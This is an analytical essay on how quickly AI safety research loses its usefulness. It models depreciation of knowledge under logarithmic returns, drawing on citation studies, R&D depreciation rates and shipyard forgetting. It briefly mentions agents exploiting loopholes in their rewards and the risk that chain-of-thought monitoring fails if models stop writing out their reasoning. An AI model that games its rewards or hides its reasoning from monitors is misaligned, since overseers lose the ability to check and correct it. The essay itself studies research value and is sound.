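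Competition for attention can make citations fall even when a paper remains useful. Della Briotta Parolo, Pan and colleagues (2015), in *Attention decay in science*, studied several disciplines and found that citations to a paper now decline faster than they used to. But the rate of decline was fairly constant when they measured time by the number of papers published instead of in years. Suppose a paper's yearly citations halve whenever its field publishes another 10,000 papers. Their half-life is ten years if the field publishes 1,000 papers a year but two years if it publishes 5,000, even if the paper is equally useful in both cases.

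Another weakness of citation data is that references to recent work may hide the continued use of old knowledge. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) found that papers on reward models published in 2025 cited work that was 3.6 years old on average, while papers on evaluation metrics, a related subject, cited work that was 5.0 years old. About 62% of the citations in the reward-model papers were to work less than two years old. The paper takes this as a sign that the research is developing quickly, and raises the concern that researchers are overlooking insights from before language models became popular. But the method behind InstructGPT's reward model dates from 2017, and later researchers can build on that work without citing the original paper.

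### When the tested model is out of date

A study of how often one chat model gives dangerous advice becomes less useful when people stop using that model. Trišović (2026), in *The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science*, measured how quickly scientists stop using language models. She tracked 62 models through more than 108,000 citing papers, counting a citation only if the researchers had used the model to produce a scientific result. Models released in 2019 reached peak use after about four years, but those released in 2023 reached it after about 18 months.

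Trišović defines a model's lifespan as the time its use stays above half its peak, and estimates that lifespans shrink by 23% with each later year of release. At that pace, they would halve every 2.7 years. If safety findings lasted only as long as the models they were about, δ would be rising rather than constant, but many last longer. For example, the finding that agents exploit loopholes in their rewards remained true after people stopped using the agents in which researchers first saw it.

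*The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (2026) found that 35 of the 40 generative AI publications it examined had tested at least one model family that already had a successor when the publication appeared. The newest model named in a publication was typically about nine months old. Only three publications clearly updated their evidence with a later model. The sample was hand-picked, so these counts do not show how common the problem is across the field. A result about an old model may still be true of its successor, but researchers have to repeat the study on the newer model to find out.

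Repeating old studies could give a better estimate of social depreciation than citations do. Researchers could take a random sample of safety papers from 2022, repeat the experiments on current models, and ask people who build or test those models which of the papers still help them. If Cook's rate of 0.03 is right, about 89% of the value of that research should remain in 2026. A rate of 0.16 would leave about 53%. Even a fairly rough survey might detect a difference this large, but it would have to include papers few people remember, because a list of famous results would make the rate look too low.

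### Candidate rates

None of the rates below directly measures how fast safety research loses its usefulness. Cook's question about 2050 comes closest, and the corrected range of 0.04 to 0.16 is a reasonable starting point for calculations, though it is one person's quick judgement about research on language models. All the rates in the table are continuous. The conventional business rate of 15% a year converts to 0.16, which matches the top of Cook's range only by coincidence.

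| Source of the rate | δ per year | Half-life (years) | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cook and Corlouer, best guess | 0.03 (0.01 to 0.2) | 23 (69 to 3.5) | Usefulness of safety research, including losses from forgetting |
| Cook and Corlouer, answers about 2050, corrected | 0.04 to 0.16 | 16 to 4.2 | Usefulness of language-model research from 2022 |
| Cook and Corlouer, direct work | 0.5 | 1.4 | Usefulness of work such as applying safety ideas to current systems |
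| BEA, government and non-profit R&D | 0.16 | 4.3 | An assumption about research that is more often basic |
| Conventional business rate | 0.16 | 4.3 | An assumption about private value |
| Hall, market-value method | 0.22 to 0.51 | 3.1 to 1.4 | Value that investors place on firms' past R&D |
| Li and Hall, software | 0.37 to 0.43 | 1.9 to 1.6 | Profit that firms draw from their own R&D |
| De Rassenfosse and Jaffe | 0.02 to 0.07 | 35 to 10 | Private value of inventions, as reported by their inventors |
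| Singh and colleagues | 0.17 | 4 | Decline in citations to NLP papers, not corrected for growth |
| Nguyen and Eger, NLP in 2022, corrected for growth | About 0 | None | Ages of cited papers after a rough allowance for the growth of the field |

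## Why are returns to research thought to be logarithmic in cumulative effort?

How much the obsolescence of safety research matters depends partly on how much progress new research brings. Under logarithmic returns, each doubling of cumulative effort adds about the same amount of progress, so going from 100 to 200 researcher-years adds about as much as going from 200 to 400. Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher at Oxford, derived this pattern from a simple model while looking for a way to compare fields that a funder might support. In *The law of logarithmic returns* (2015), he calls it a law only in the sense that Moore's law is one, as an approximation. Moore's law is the observation that the density of computer chips doubles about every two years.

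### A field as a list of problems

Cotton-Barratt models a field as a list of separate problems, each with a difficulty (the work needed to solve it) and a benefit (the value of the solution). He assumes that difficulties range fairly smoothly over several orders of magnitude, so that about as many problems take between 10 and 100 days of work as between 100 and 1,000. He also assumes that hard problems are worth the same on average as easy ones, and that no single benefit is far larger than the rest. In the simplest version, researchers solve the problems in order from easiest to hardest.

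Suppose a field has ten problems at each power of ten.

| Difficulty of each problem (days) | Work to solve all ten (days) | Cumulative effort (days) | Problems solved so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 10 | 100 | 110 | 20 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 1,110 | 30 |
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 11,110 | 40 |
| 10,000 | 100,000 | 111,110 | 50 |

From one row to the next, cumulative effort rises about tenfold and researchers solve ten more problems. Each group of ten costs so much more than all the easier ones together that the earlier work hardly affects the total. Because benefits are unrelated to difficulty, each group is also worth about the same. As long as no research loses value, the knowledge stock K equals cumulative effort, and progress follows

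P = a·ln K.

Here a is 10/ln 10, or about 4.3, so each doubling of effort solves three more problems.

If a problem that is ten times harder were worth twice as much on average, each row would add twice as much progress as the row above, and progress would grow roughly as K^0.3. Harder problems could plausibly be worth more in safety research, where the hardest ones may be those of the most capable systems.

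Researchers seldom know in advance which problems are easy, so Cotton-Barratt also tried the opposite extreme, in which they know nothing about difficulty and put equal effort into every problem. In his example, a field has 100 equally valuable problems, each 5% harder than the one before. After 1,000 units of effort, the researchers have solved 58 of them, compared with 80 if they had taken the easiest first. After 2,000 units, they have solved 81. If returns were exactly logarithmic, an extra unit of effort at 2,000 units would be worth half as much as at 1,000. In this example it is worth about 70% as much, or 53% with 200 problems, which cover a wider range of difficulty. Returns are therefore roughly logarithmic even when researchers don't know which problems are easy, provided that the field is far from running out of problems.

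A similar result holds for a single problem if nobody knows how hard it is. Suppose a problem could take anywhere from 10 to 100,000 days, and each tenfold interval in that range is equally likely to contain the answer. Every tenfold increase in effort then adds 25 percentage points to the chance of having solved it. Cotton-Barratt proposes this model for problems such as building an economical fusion reactor. The model gives the returns a funder should expect before the work begins. The actual returns from a single problem are all or nothing, but the total returns from a field with many problems should be close to logarithmic.

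### Exponential effort and linear progress

If effort E has been growing at a constant rate g for a long time, cumulative effort is E/g and grows at the same rate. Its logarithm rises by g every year, so progress rises by a·g every year. Exponentially growing effort therefore produces only linear progress.

This lets us estimate a. Cotton-Barratt gives the example of medical research whose total resources grow by 3% a year while healthy life expectancy rises by six months a decade, or 0.6 months a year. Dividing 0.6 by ln 1.03 puts a at about 20 months. Doubling all the medical research ever done would then add 14 months of healthy life.

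The philosopher Nicholas Rescher had already reached the same law in 1978. He observed that the resources of science were growing exponentially while first-rate discoveries accumulated at a steady pace, and concluded that returns must be logarithmic. Cotton-Barratt found this work only after his own model had made the same prediction.

Rescher's *Epistemology* (2003) adds a theoretical argument. Rescher distinguishes knowledge from information by its significance, and measures the significance of new information by its size relative to the information people already have. Adding up these proportional increases makes knowledge grow with the logarithm of information. But this result follows largely from how he defines significance, so the case for logarithmic returns depends mainly on the historical evidence.

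According to Rescher, the scientific literature has grown by about 5% a year for two centuries, and the number of scientists has grown at a similar rate. He argues that the most important discoveries have nevertheless come at a constant pace, citing the size of encyclopedias and the number of Nobel Prizes, academy memberships and honorary degrees. Some of these are poor measures. Nobel Prizes are awarded once a year in a fixed set of fields, so their number would hardly change even if scientists made ten times as many great discoveries.

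The result also depends on how important a finding must be to count. Rescher estimates that the literature doubles about every 15 years, but that the number of important findings below the very highest level doubles perhaps every 30 years. If that is right, the number of these findings grows with the square root of the size of the literature, which is much faster than its logarithm.

### Drugs, production costs and computer chips

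One of Cotton-Barratt's several examples from outside pure science is drug development. The total number of drugs approved in the United States has risen roughly in a straight line, although the resources going into development grew exponentially. He acknowledges that companies developing the easiest drugs first may not fully explain this.

Another example is the experience curve, the tendency for a product's cost to fall by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles. If the percentage is 20%, a product that costs $100 will cost $80 after one doubling and $64 after two. Cotton-Barratt derives this from logarithmic returns by assuming that the effort producers put into learning is proportional to how much they make, and that each improvement cuts the cost by the same percentage. Each doubling of production then brings the same number of improvements, and so the same percentage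 fall in cost. Both assumptions are plausible, but the curve supports logarithmic returns only if they are true.

He suggests that Moore's law is also an experience curve, with production growing exponentially. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* reports that keeping chip density doubling takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Measured in doublings, progress has been steady while effort grew, as the logarithmic law predicts, but measured in chip density it has been exponential. Whether returns look logarithmic thus depends on the unit of progress, and safety research has no agreed unit.

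Much of this evidence shows that returns diminish, but not that they are logarithmic. A commenter on *Constant growth rates in response to exponentially increasing inputs* asks why the effort required should grow exponentially with progress and not, for example, quadratically. If it grows quadratically, progress grows with the square root of effort, which can be hard to distinguish from a logarithm over a short period with noisy data.

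### Young fields and old ones

The model works best in the middle of a field's life. At the start, P = a·ln K makes the first unit of effort infinitely valuable, which is impossible. At the end, researchers run out of problems; in the invented field above, they can solve no more than 50. Cotton-Barratt thinks progress may be faster than the law predicts early on and slower late.

Wagner-Döbler (2001), in *Rescher's Principle of Decreasing Marginal Returns of Scientific Research*, tested the logarithmic law on nineteenth-century mathematics and physics by comparing the number of first-rate contributors with the total number of people working in each field. A logarithm fitted the data except in the early phases, where a square root fitted better. Returns also fluctuated a lot, which Wagner-Döbler takes as a sign that science progresses in cycles. Cotton-Barratt doubts whether the number of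 first-rate contributors measures a field's progress well, but the better fit of a square root in the early phases matters here because AI safety is a young field.

*Pareto distributed opportunities imply isoelastic utility* gives another reason to doubt that returns are logarithmic. It assumes that a few ways to spend money are very cost-effective, that the number of opportunities rises rapidly as their quality falls, and that funders take the best first. The value of the next dollar then falls in proportion to K^(−η), where K is the total spent so far and η depends on how rapidly the number of opportunities rises. Returns are logarithmic if η = 1 and follow a square root if η = 0.5. In 2021 the grantmaker Open Philanthropy used η = 0.375 for money spent through the charity evaluator GiveWell, though it has since written that it treats the returns to grantmaking as logarithmic by default.

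In a reply to the post, Cotton-Barratt still preferred his own assumption about how hard it is to find important breakthroughs. He thought the alternative might suit research funding better, since a funder can always find plenty of mediocre research to pay for.

### Why neglected problems look more valuable

If progress is P = a·ln K, the value of one more unit of effort is the slope of that curve,

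dP/dK = a/K.

If a is the same in both fields, an extra researcher-year is therefore worth 100 times as much in a field with 1,000 researcher-years behind it as in one with 100,000. This supports using neglectedness to choose problems, because the fields that have received the least effort still have easy problems left.

*Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty* (Cotton-Barratt, 2014) derives a similar formula for a single problem. The value of an extra unit of resources is kB/z, where B is the benefit of a solution, z is the total spent so far, and k reflects how tractable the problem is. These terms correspond to scale, neglectedness and tractability, the three factors that GiveWell and the careers organisation 80,000 Hours already used informally to choose causes.

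In this model, tractability usually varies less than the other two factors. If a solution is possible and could come at any time, k is inversely proportional to the logarithm of the factor by which total spending might have to grow before success. That logarithm is 4.6 for hundredfold growth and 9.2 for ten-thousandfold growth, so a hundredfold error about difficulty changes the result by only a factor of two. Past effort enters the formula without a logarithm, so a tenfold error there changes the result tenfold.

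In the formula, neglectedness depends on cumulative effort, though people often judge it by how many researchers work on a problem now. If two fields each have 100 researchers today, but one has been growing at 25% a year and the other at 5%, their cumulative efforts are 100/0.25 = 400 and 100/0.05 = 2,000 researcher-years. By this measure, the faster-growing field is five times as neglected.

Neglectedness is a weaker guide if returns are not quite logarithmic. The percentages below compare the value of an extra unit of effort before and after cumulative effort grows.

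| Returns | After effort doubles | After effort grows tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic (η = 1) | 50% | 10% |
| Square root (η = 0.5) | 71% | 32% |
| Open Philanthropy's figure for GiveWell (η = 0.375) | 77% | 42% |

With square-root returns, an extra researcher-year would be worth only ten times as much in a field that has had 1,000 researcher-years of work as in one that has had 100,000. With logarithmic returns, it would be worth a hundred times as much, so someone who applied the logarithmic rule to young fields with square-root returns would exaggerate the case for the most neglected ones.

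### What has to last

If K is cumulative effort, the formula P = a·ln K gives old effort the same weight as new effort. This is correct only if solved problems stay solved, their benefits last, and the set of problems stays fixed.

Cotton-Barratt says his model is for problems that people need to solve only once. He writes that answering a question for the first time can take enormous work, while answering it again is trivial. This is true of a mathematical proof that someone has written down, but less true of practical skills, which is why some experience curves include forgetting.

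Cotton-Barratt says that a solution usually brings a continuing stream of benefits, because people can use it repeatedly. His exception is breaking a cypher to read a single message, with techniques that nobody expects to need again. Safety research that works on only one kind of system is in a similar position if developers stop building that kind.

The model also assumes, less explicitly, that the set of problems is fixed. Cotton-Barratt notes that the number of questions in a real field usually grows as people work on it. Rescher made the stronger claim that every answer leads to at least one new question, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nicholas Rescher*. The difficulty of problems can also change. One objection, raised in a Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of another of Rescher's books, is that new concepts can remove old complexities, which would make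 some hard problems easy.

A paradigm change breaks the assumptions about benefits and about the set of problems. Orseau and Armstrong's result on Q-learning is still correct, but it doesn't help developers who use other algorithms. Reasoning agents also brought problems that chat models did not have, such as how to keep written reasoning readable during reinforcement learning.

Whether a solved problem stays solved depends on how broadly it is described. If the problem in refusal training was to make a model refuse in conversation, it stayed solved when models gained tools, but if it was to stop AI systems from helping with harm, it came back. The narrow description is better for this model of research returns because it avoids counting the same loss twice. The old solution is still correct but worth less, and refusal with tools is counted as a new problem.

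When a new paradigm makes old results useless, researchers lose some of their progress, but the new problems it brings can make their next efforts more productive. In the invented field, after 11,110 days of work, the next problem takes 10,000 days. If a new paradigm adds ten problems at each level of difficulty, researchers can solve 20 of them in the next 110 days. Progress would look very fast for a while, though some of it would only replace what the change had made useless.

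Cotton-Barratt himself did not expect superintelligent systems to use the architectures of the time, according to the summary of a project on AI safety priorities in *AI Researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt* (Kumar, 2016). The summary suggests that this may be a reason to build up the field's long-term ability to do research.

The historical evidence cannot settle whether progress lasts, because it counts discoveries when people make them and never removes them later. A drug that regulators withdraw stays in the total of approvals, and a physicist keeps a Nobel Prize after a better theory replaces the one that earned it. Rescher believed that scientists' ideas about nature change radically and often, yet none of his measures falls when scientists abandon an idea. At most, this evidence supports logarithmic returns for the total number of discoveries ever made, which can keep rising while the amount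 of useful knowledge falls.

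## Do logarithmic returns survive if knowledge loses value steadily?

Replacing cumulative effort in Cotton-Barratt's formula with the economists' knowledge stock shows what changes if research loses value. What follows is an original calculation, not a published result. It needs two equations:

dK/dt = E − δK

P = a·ln K

Each year, the knowledge stock K gains that year's effort E and loses a share δ of what it already held. Each doubling of K adds a·ln 2, or about 0.69a, to progress.

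### Constant effort

Suppose a field starts with no knowledge and puts in 100 researcher-years every year. At first it has little knowledge to lose, so the stock grows by almost 100 a year. As the stock K grows, the yearly loss δK rises towards the yearly effort E. The stock can never exceed E/δ, which is about 667 researcher-years at δ = 0.15.

| Years since the start | Cumulative effort | Knowledge stock at δ = 0.15 |
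|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 518 |
| 20 | 2,000 | 633 |
| 40 | 4,000 | 665 |

Cumulative effort doubles between year 20 and year 40, so a field without depreciation would gain 0.69a, while a field with depreciation gains 0.05a. By then, almost all the work in the field with depreciation goes into replacing lost knowledge, and progress has nearly stopped. Progress would also slow without depreciation, because each doubling takes twice as long as the one before, but it would never stop.

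### Growing effort

If effort grows at a constant rate g, the stock eventually grows at the same rate. Its yearly growth gK must then equal E − δK, which gives

K = E / (g + δ).

Without depreciation the stock would be E/g. Depreciation therefore leaves the field with a fixed fraction of its cumulative effort, g/(g + δ). A fixed fraction of something that grows exponentially also grows exponentially, and at the same rate, so progress still rises in a straight line by a·g a year. Its level is lower by a·ln(1 + δ/g). At a pace of a·g a year, this puts the field

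ln(1 + δ/g) / g

years behind where it would be without depreciation.

If g = 0.25, so that effort doubles every 2.8 years, and δ = 0.15, the delay is 0.47/0.25, or about 1.9 years, and it doesn't grow over time. The table adds two other depreciation rates. The lower is Cook's best guess for safety research, and the higher is close to Li and Hall's estimates for software.

| δ | Share of cumulative effort still useful | Share of each year's effort that replaces losses | Years behind |
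|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 89% | 11% | 0.5 |
| 0.15 | 63% | 38% | 1.9 |
| 0.4 | 38% | 62% | 3.8 |

Even if research lost its value as fast as software firms' R&D loses its profits, the field would be less than four years behind where it would be if knowledge kept its value. Progress therefore stays linear under steady depreciation, as long as effort keeps growing exponentially.

The delay is short only because the field grows so quickly. At δ = 0.15, the delay would be 9.2 years for a field growing at a rate of 0.10, and 61 years for one growing by 3% a year, the figure in Cotton-Barratt's example of medical research.

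Rapid growth also has to end at some point because, as Cotton-Barratt notes, a field's share of the economy cannot increase exponentially forever. Suppose effort in the field with g = 0.25 and δ = 0.15 suddenly stopped growing. The stock would rise gradually from E/0.40 towards E/0.15, adding a total of 0.98a to progress. The field gained that much every 3.9 years while effort was growing, but now it would be all the progress still to come. Without depreciation, the field would make the same gain in 6.7 years and then keep progressing.

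If research stopped, the stock would shrink at the rate δ and progress would fall by a·δ, or 0.15a, every year. Each year would undo about seven months of progress at the old pace.

When effort grows at a steady rate, historical data also can't show whether knowledge depreciates. Cotton-Barratt's way of estimating *a* from past progress gives the same answer whatever δ is. So linear progress from exponentially growing effort is compatible both with knowledge that lasts forever and with knowledge that loses a third of its value every year. To tell the two apart, researchers need data from a period when effort fell or stopped.

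### The value of recent and older work

Under logarithmic returns, one more unit of work is worth a/K when researchers finish it. Depreciation makes K smaller, so new work is worth more, by a factor of 1 + δ/g. At g = 0.25 and δ = 0.15 the factor is 1.6. The work then loses value as it ages. If a field had done one unit less work s years ago, its progress today would be lower by

a·e^(−δs)·(g + δ)/E.

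Without depreciation, the difference would be a·g/E whatever the age of the work. The two are equal when

s = ln(1 + δ/g) / δ,

which is 3.1 years at these rates. Work from the last 3.1 years contributes more to present progress than it would if knowledge never lost value, and older work contributes less.

| δ | Value of new work | Break-even age (years) | Value of ten-year-old work |
|---|---|---|---|
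| 0.03 | 1.12 | 3.8 | 0.83 |
| 0.15 | 1.6 | 3.1 | 0.36 |
| 0.4 | 2.6 | 2.4 | 0.05 |

Both value columns give the work's value as a multiple of what it would be worth without depreciation. The choice of δ has little effect on the break-even age but a very large effect on the value of ten-year-old work.

It might seem that depreciation must make research a worse investment, but this depends on when people need the results. A new unit of work starts out adding a·(g + δ)/E to progress. This contribution shrinks at the rate g + δ, because the work loses value while the growing stock makes any single unit matter less. Added up over all future years, it comes to

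a/E,

which does not depend on δ at all. Depreciation brings the benefits forward without changing their sum. Someone who wants AI systems to be as safe as possible in every year, and cares equally about all years, has no reason to value safety research less because it depreciates. Someone who cares more about the near future should value it slightly more.

The answer is different for someone who cares about a single date, such as the arrival of AGI. If δ is 0.15 and AGI is ten years away, a unit of work today will contribute 36% of what it would without depreciation. If AGI is two years away, the unit will contribute 19% more than it would without depreciation.

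Depreciation also changes comparisons between fields. If past effort counts in full, a field of 100 researchers growing at 25% a year is five times as neglected as a field of the same size growing at 5%. If knowledge in both depreciates at 15% a year, their stocks are 100/(0.25 + 0.15) = 250 and 100/(0.05 + 0.15) = 500, so an extra researcher-year is worth twice as much in the faster-growing field. The faster knowledge depreciates, the more sensible it is to judge neglectedness by how many people work on a problem now.

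### Decay of progress instead of effort

In the model so far, past effort loses value. The outcome is much worse if the progress itself does. A field with exponentially growing effort gains a·g a year before losses, so if it also loses a share δ of everything it has achieved,

dP/dt = a·g − δP.

Progress now stops rising when the losses equal the gains, at

P = a·g/δ.

With g = 0.25 and δ = 0.15, the ceiling is 1.67a, which a field that lost nothing would reach in 6.7 years. A field that starts from zero gets halfway to the ceiling in 4.6 years and reaches 1.58a after 20 years, compared with 5a if it lost nothing. With the same g, the ceiling is 8.3a at δ = 0.03 and 0.63a at δ = 0.4.

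If knowledge loses value steadily, exponentially growing effort is only enough to keep a field at its current level. For progress to rise linearly, the growth rate of effort would have to increase every year, which no field could manage for long. With constant effort, the field would eventually lose more knowledge than it gained, because new gains shrink as the remaining problems get harder, while old gains continue to fade.

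A 15% loss means something different in each equation, though the two look almost the same. If a field loses 15% of its knowledge stock, its progress falls by a·ln(1/0.85), or about 0.16a, however much progress it has made. If it loses 15% of its progress, the loss is larger for fields that have made more progress. A field with progress of 10a would lose 1.5a, about nine times as much.

### Problems that can be solved again and problems that can't

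Treating a field as a list of problems, as Cotton-Barratt does, helps show when each version applies. In the invented field with ten problems at each power of ten in difficulty, researchers had solved 40 after 11,110 days of work. Suppose that from then on, 15% of the solutions at every level of difficulty stop working each year.

Researchers may be able to solve the same problems again for the new systems with as much work as the first time. If so, keeping all 40 solved takes 15% of 11,110 days, or about 1,670 days of work a year, leaving the rest of their time for new problems. This is the first model, dK/dt = E − δK, where K is the work it would take to solve from scratch everything that is currently solved.

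In the second model, progress decays and lost solutions cannot be restored. The field loses the benefits of six of its 40 solved problems in the first year. The easy problems are already used up, so to make up for the loss, researchers have to solve six problems from the next level, which takes 60,000 days.

Refusal training resembles the first case, because developers had to repeat much of it for agents but did not have to invent a new approach. Adapting an old solution may also take less work than finding it did. If it takes a fifth of the original work, solutions that fail at a rate of 0.15 a year require no more work to replace than a δ of 0.03 would. But adapting can also take more work than the original, as when evaluators have to replace a suite of software tasks with much longer ones.

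Monitoring a model's written reasoning could become an example of the second case. Nobody had to solve a hard problem to make it possible, but if models stop writing down the reasoning that matters, repeating the research of 2025 will not make monitoring work again. Developers would need another source of evidence.

Progress also decays when a problem disappears along with the technology that caused it, as when New York no longer had horse manure in its streets and stopped needing methods for removing it. The research stops being useful, but no safety is lost.

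AI safety research probably suffers both kinds of loss, and the balance between them matters more than the exact value of δ. If only one lost solution in ten is beyond repair, the ceiling rises about tenfold, to roughly 17a. Even without losses, the field would take 67 years to achieve that much, so the ceiling would hardly matter for decades. New kinds of systems also bring new problems, and if some of these are easy, the field can gain more than a·g a year. Losses may also come in jumps instead of at a constant rate.

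### What shipyards forgot

Experience curves offer a way to test the first model, because economists have estimated how much of their experience manufacturers lose. Bongers (2017), in *Learning and forgetting in the jet fighter aircraft industry*, reviews these studies. In the standard formula for an experience curve, also called a learning curve, the hours of work that a unit requires are

h × K^(−b),

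where h is the number of hours for the first unit, K is experience, usually measured by cumulative production, and b describes how quickly the manufacturer learns. The logarithm of the hours falls by b·ln K, so this is the logarithmic law with b in place of a. To allow for forgetting, economists let experience shrink at a constant exponential rate δ and grow with each new unit, exactly as the knowledge stock does.

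The most studied case is the Liberty ship, a cargo vessel that American shipyards built during the Second World War. Bongers reports that 16 yards built 2,580 ships of the same type, so early and late production are unusually easy to compare. Between December 1941 and December 1944, the labour needed to build one ship fell by 55%.

Argote, Beckman and Epple (1990) used data from 13 of the yards to test whether this experience lasted. They estimated that only 3.2% of the knowledge a yard had at the start of a year would remain at the end. That is a continuous depreciation rate of 3.4 a year and a half-life of about ten weeks, far faster than any estimate for business R&D. They also concluded that a yard could lose knowledge while still building ships, not only when production stopped.

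Thompson (2007), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, went back to primary sources at the National Archives to control for changes in the mix of ships, try other forms of the learning curve and examine labour turnover. The mix matters because a yard that switches to an unfamiliar ship will need more labour even if it has forgotten nothing. Thompson found much lower rates of forgetting, which "may well be zero".

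The blog post *The Organisational Forgetting Curve* quotes a summary by César Hidalgo, who studies how economies accumulate knowledge. He gives Thompson's rate as 3% to 6% a month, compared with 15% to 25% for Argote, Beckman and Epple, and writes that a yard that stopped building would lose half its knowledge in about a year. That is right at 6% a month, but at 3% losing half would take nearly two years.

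The table shows what the estimates would mean for a yard that stops building for a year and then restarts. It assumes that each doubling of experience cuts the labour per ship by 20%, which is within the 12% to 24% range that Bongers reports from an early study of the Liberty yards.

| Estimate | Knowledge left after a year | δ per year | Extra labour for the next ship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argote, Beckman and Epple | 3.2% | 3.4 | 203% |
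| Re-estimate, 6% a month | 48% | 0.74 | 27% |
| Re-estimate, 3% a month | 69% | 0.37 | 12% |
| No forgetting | 100% | 0 | 0% |

On the first estimate, the yard would need three times as much labour as before, and on the re-estimates only a little more. Economists studying the same shipyards have found anything from almost total forgetting to none, depending on the data and on what else they controlled for.

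### Aircraft, strikes and missing parts

A similar dispute followed research on aircraft. Benkard (2000) found substantial forgetting in the production of Lockheed's L-1011 airliner. The L-1011 was a good test because its rate of production varied widely, and economists can tell forgetting from slow learning only if production falls at some point.

According to Clement (2011), *Is forgetting a problem?*, Kleiner, Nickelsburg and Pilarski disagreed about the cause. They looked at costs before and after labour strikes on the L-1011 and on McDonnell Douglas's MD-80, and found that costs rose slightly around each strike and quickly returned to normal. They then built a model of MD-80 production that included strikes, parts shortages, and grounded aircraft, for which airlines may demand parts from planes still on the production line. The model matched actual costs closely without including any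 organisational forgetting. Adding strikes and an indirect measure of shortages to the L-1011 analysis also greatly reduced the role of forgetting.

Nickelsburg and Pilarski had worked on MD-80 costs at McDonnell Douglas, so they knew what had happened on the assembly line. They had no direct data on missing parts for the L-1011, which makes that result less certain. The strikes are also a weak test of whether a company forgets. Managers and supervisors took over the strikers' work and kept their own knowledge fresh, so a strike could show at most how much individual workers had forgotten.

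Brachet and David (2011), in *On The Determinants of Organizational Forgetting*, used data from ambulance companies to try to separate the experience lost when employees leave from the decline in the skills of those who stay. They found that organizational forgetting did occur, partly because individual skills declined considerably.

These rates are not estimates of δ for safety research. Shipyards lost knowledge that would still have been useful, because the next ship was the same as the last. Safety researchers write their results down, so they should forget less, but the systems they study change. The disputes do show how easily an economist can mistake another setback for depreciation. If safety progress slowed in a year when many researchers changed jobs or lacked access to the newest models, the slowdown would look like obsolescence to anyone who had not recorded those causes.

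Bongers's own results come closer to the situation in AI, because they concern a product that varies. Lockheed Martin builds three significantly different versions of its F-35 fighter at the same time. Each doubling of production cut the cost of the F-35A by about 9%, compared with about 14% for two earlier fighters, the F-22A and the Super Hornet. Bongers attributes the difference to building several versions at once, and cites Kleiner, Nickelsburg and Pilarski, who similarly found that costs rose when McDonnell Douglas built the DC-9 and the MD-80 on the same assembly line.

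On these figures, the F-35A made only about 63% as much progress with each doubling of experience as the other two fighters did. In the model, variety lowered a instead of raising δ. Lowering a does more damage in the long run, because a growing field that loses knowledge steadily ends up a fixed number of years behind, while one that learns less from every doubling falls further behind each year.

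## What changes if knowledge is lost in sudden shifts?

The steady model removes the same share of the knowledge stock every year, but AI safety research has lost value unevenly. Many losses came when language models replaced game-playing agents or when reasoning agents replaced chat models, though some tests became too easy between those shifts. A sudden-shift model leaves all knowledge intact while a paradigm lasts and removes a share φ of the stock when the next one arrives. Progress is still P = a·ln K. The calculations below are original, not published results.

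### The same average stock with less progress

Suppose a field's stock is 200 researcher-years half the time and 800 the other half, so it averages 500. Compared with a field that always has 500, its progress is 0.92a lower at 200 and 0.47a higher at 800. Its average progress is therefore 0.22a lower, the same as if its stock were always 400. Under logarithmic returns, a stock that varies always yields less progress on average than a constant stock with the same average, because losing 300 researcher-years lowers progress more than gaining 300 raises it.

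The disadvantage of sudden shifts is small for a fast-growing field. If effort grows at a rate of 0.25 and a shift destroys 60% of the stock every five years, the stock rises from 1.29 times the current year's effort just after a shift to 3.22 times just before the next. The average is 2.45, the same as under a steady depreciation rate of 0.16. Average progress is 0.03a lower with shifts than with steady depreciation, and the field makes that up in about six weeks. Even if each shift destroyed 90% of the stock, the field would make up the difference in less than half a year.

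The timing of the shifts matters much more. Just after a shift, the field with 60% losses is 2.6 years behind one with steady depreciation, and just before the next shift it is 1.1 years ahead. The choice between the two models makes little difference to estimates of how safe AI systems are on average, but it could matter a great deal for estimates of how safe they are on a single date, such as the arrival of AGI.

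An uneven stock of research is a disadvantage only if each addition is worth less than the one before. Cook and Corlouer assume instead that the probability of AGI going well follows an S-shaped curve, on which research adds little at first, then a lot, then little again. On the lower part of the curve, an uneven stock gives a better average chance than a steady stock of the same average size, because only the high points come close to being enough.

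### A shift one year before the deadline

Suppose effort grows at a rate of 0.25, and one year before people need the knowledge, a shift destroys 60% of the stock. If effort at the deadline is 1 unit a year, cumulative effort is 1/0.25 = 4.00 units. Work from the last year accounts for 0.88 of this and older work for 3.12. Only 40% of the older work is still useful, so the stock is

0.88 + 0.4 × 3.12 = 2.13.

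The shift lowers progress by a·ln(4.00/2.13), or 0.63a. The field was gaining 0.25a per year, so this sets it back about 2.5 years. An extra unit of useful work now adds about 1.9 times as much progress (4.00/2.13) as it would have without the shift, because there is less other useful work.

In general, if the shift comes s years before the deadline, the setback in years is

−ln(1 − φ·e^(−gs)) / g.

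The table shows how it changes with s when φ = 0.6 and g = 0.25.

| Years from shift to deadline | Stock at the deadline | Setback (years) | Value of an extra useful unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.60 | 3.7 | 2.5 |
| 1 | 2.13 | 2.5 | 1.9 |
| 2 | 2.54 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 3.31 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 3.80 | 0.2 | 1.1 |

The field recovers because new work soon outweighs everything done before the shift. In a field growing at a rate of 0.05, older work makes up a much larger share of the total, so the same shift a year before the deadline would set the field back 17 years.

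The higher value of an extra unit applies only to work that is useful at the deadline. Research from before the shift keeps 40% of its usefulness on average, so its average value is 0.4 × 1.9, or about three quarters of what it would have been without the shift. Few pieces will be close to that average, because some will still be fully useful and worth 1.9 times as much, while others will be worth nothing.

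### General and specific knowledge

General knowledge stays useful under a new paradigm, while specific knowledge is useful only under the paradigm in which researchers produced it. If all knowledge is one or the other, φ is the share of the stock that is specific. The next table keeps the shift one year before the deadline and varies the share of older knowledge that is general.

| General share of older knowledge | Stock at the deadline | Setback (years) | Value of an extra useful unit |
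|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3.69 | 0.3 | 1.1 |
| 70% | 3.07 | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| 40% | 2.13 | 2.5 | 1.9 |
| 10% | 1.20 | 4.8 | 3.3 |
| None | 0.88 | 6.0 | 4.5 |

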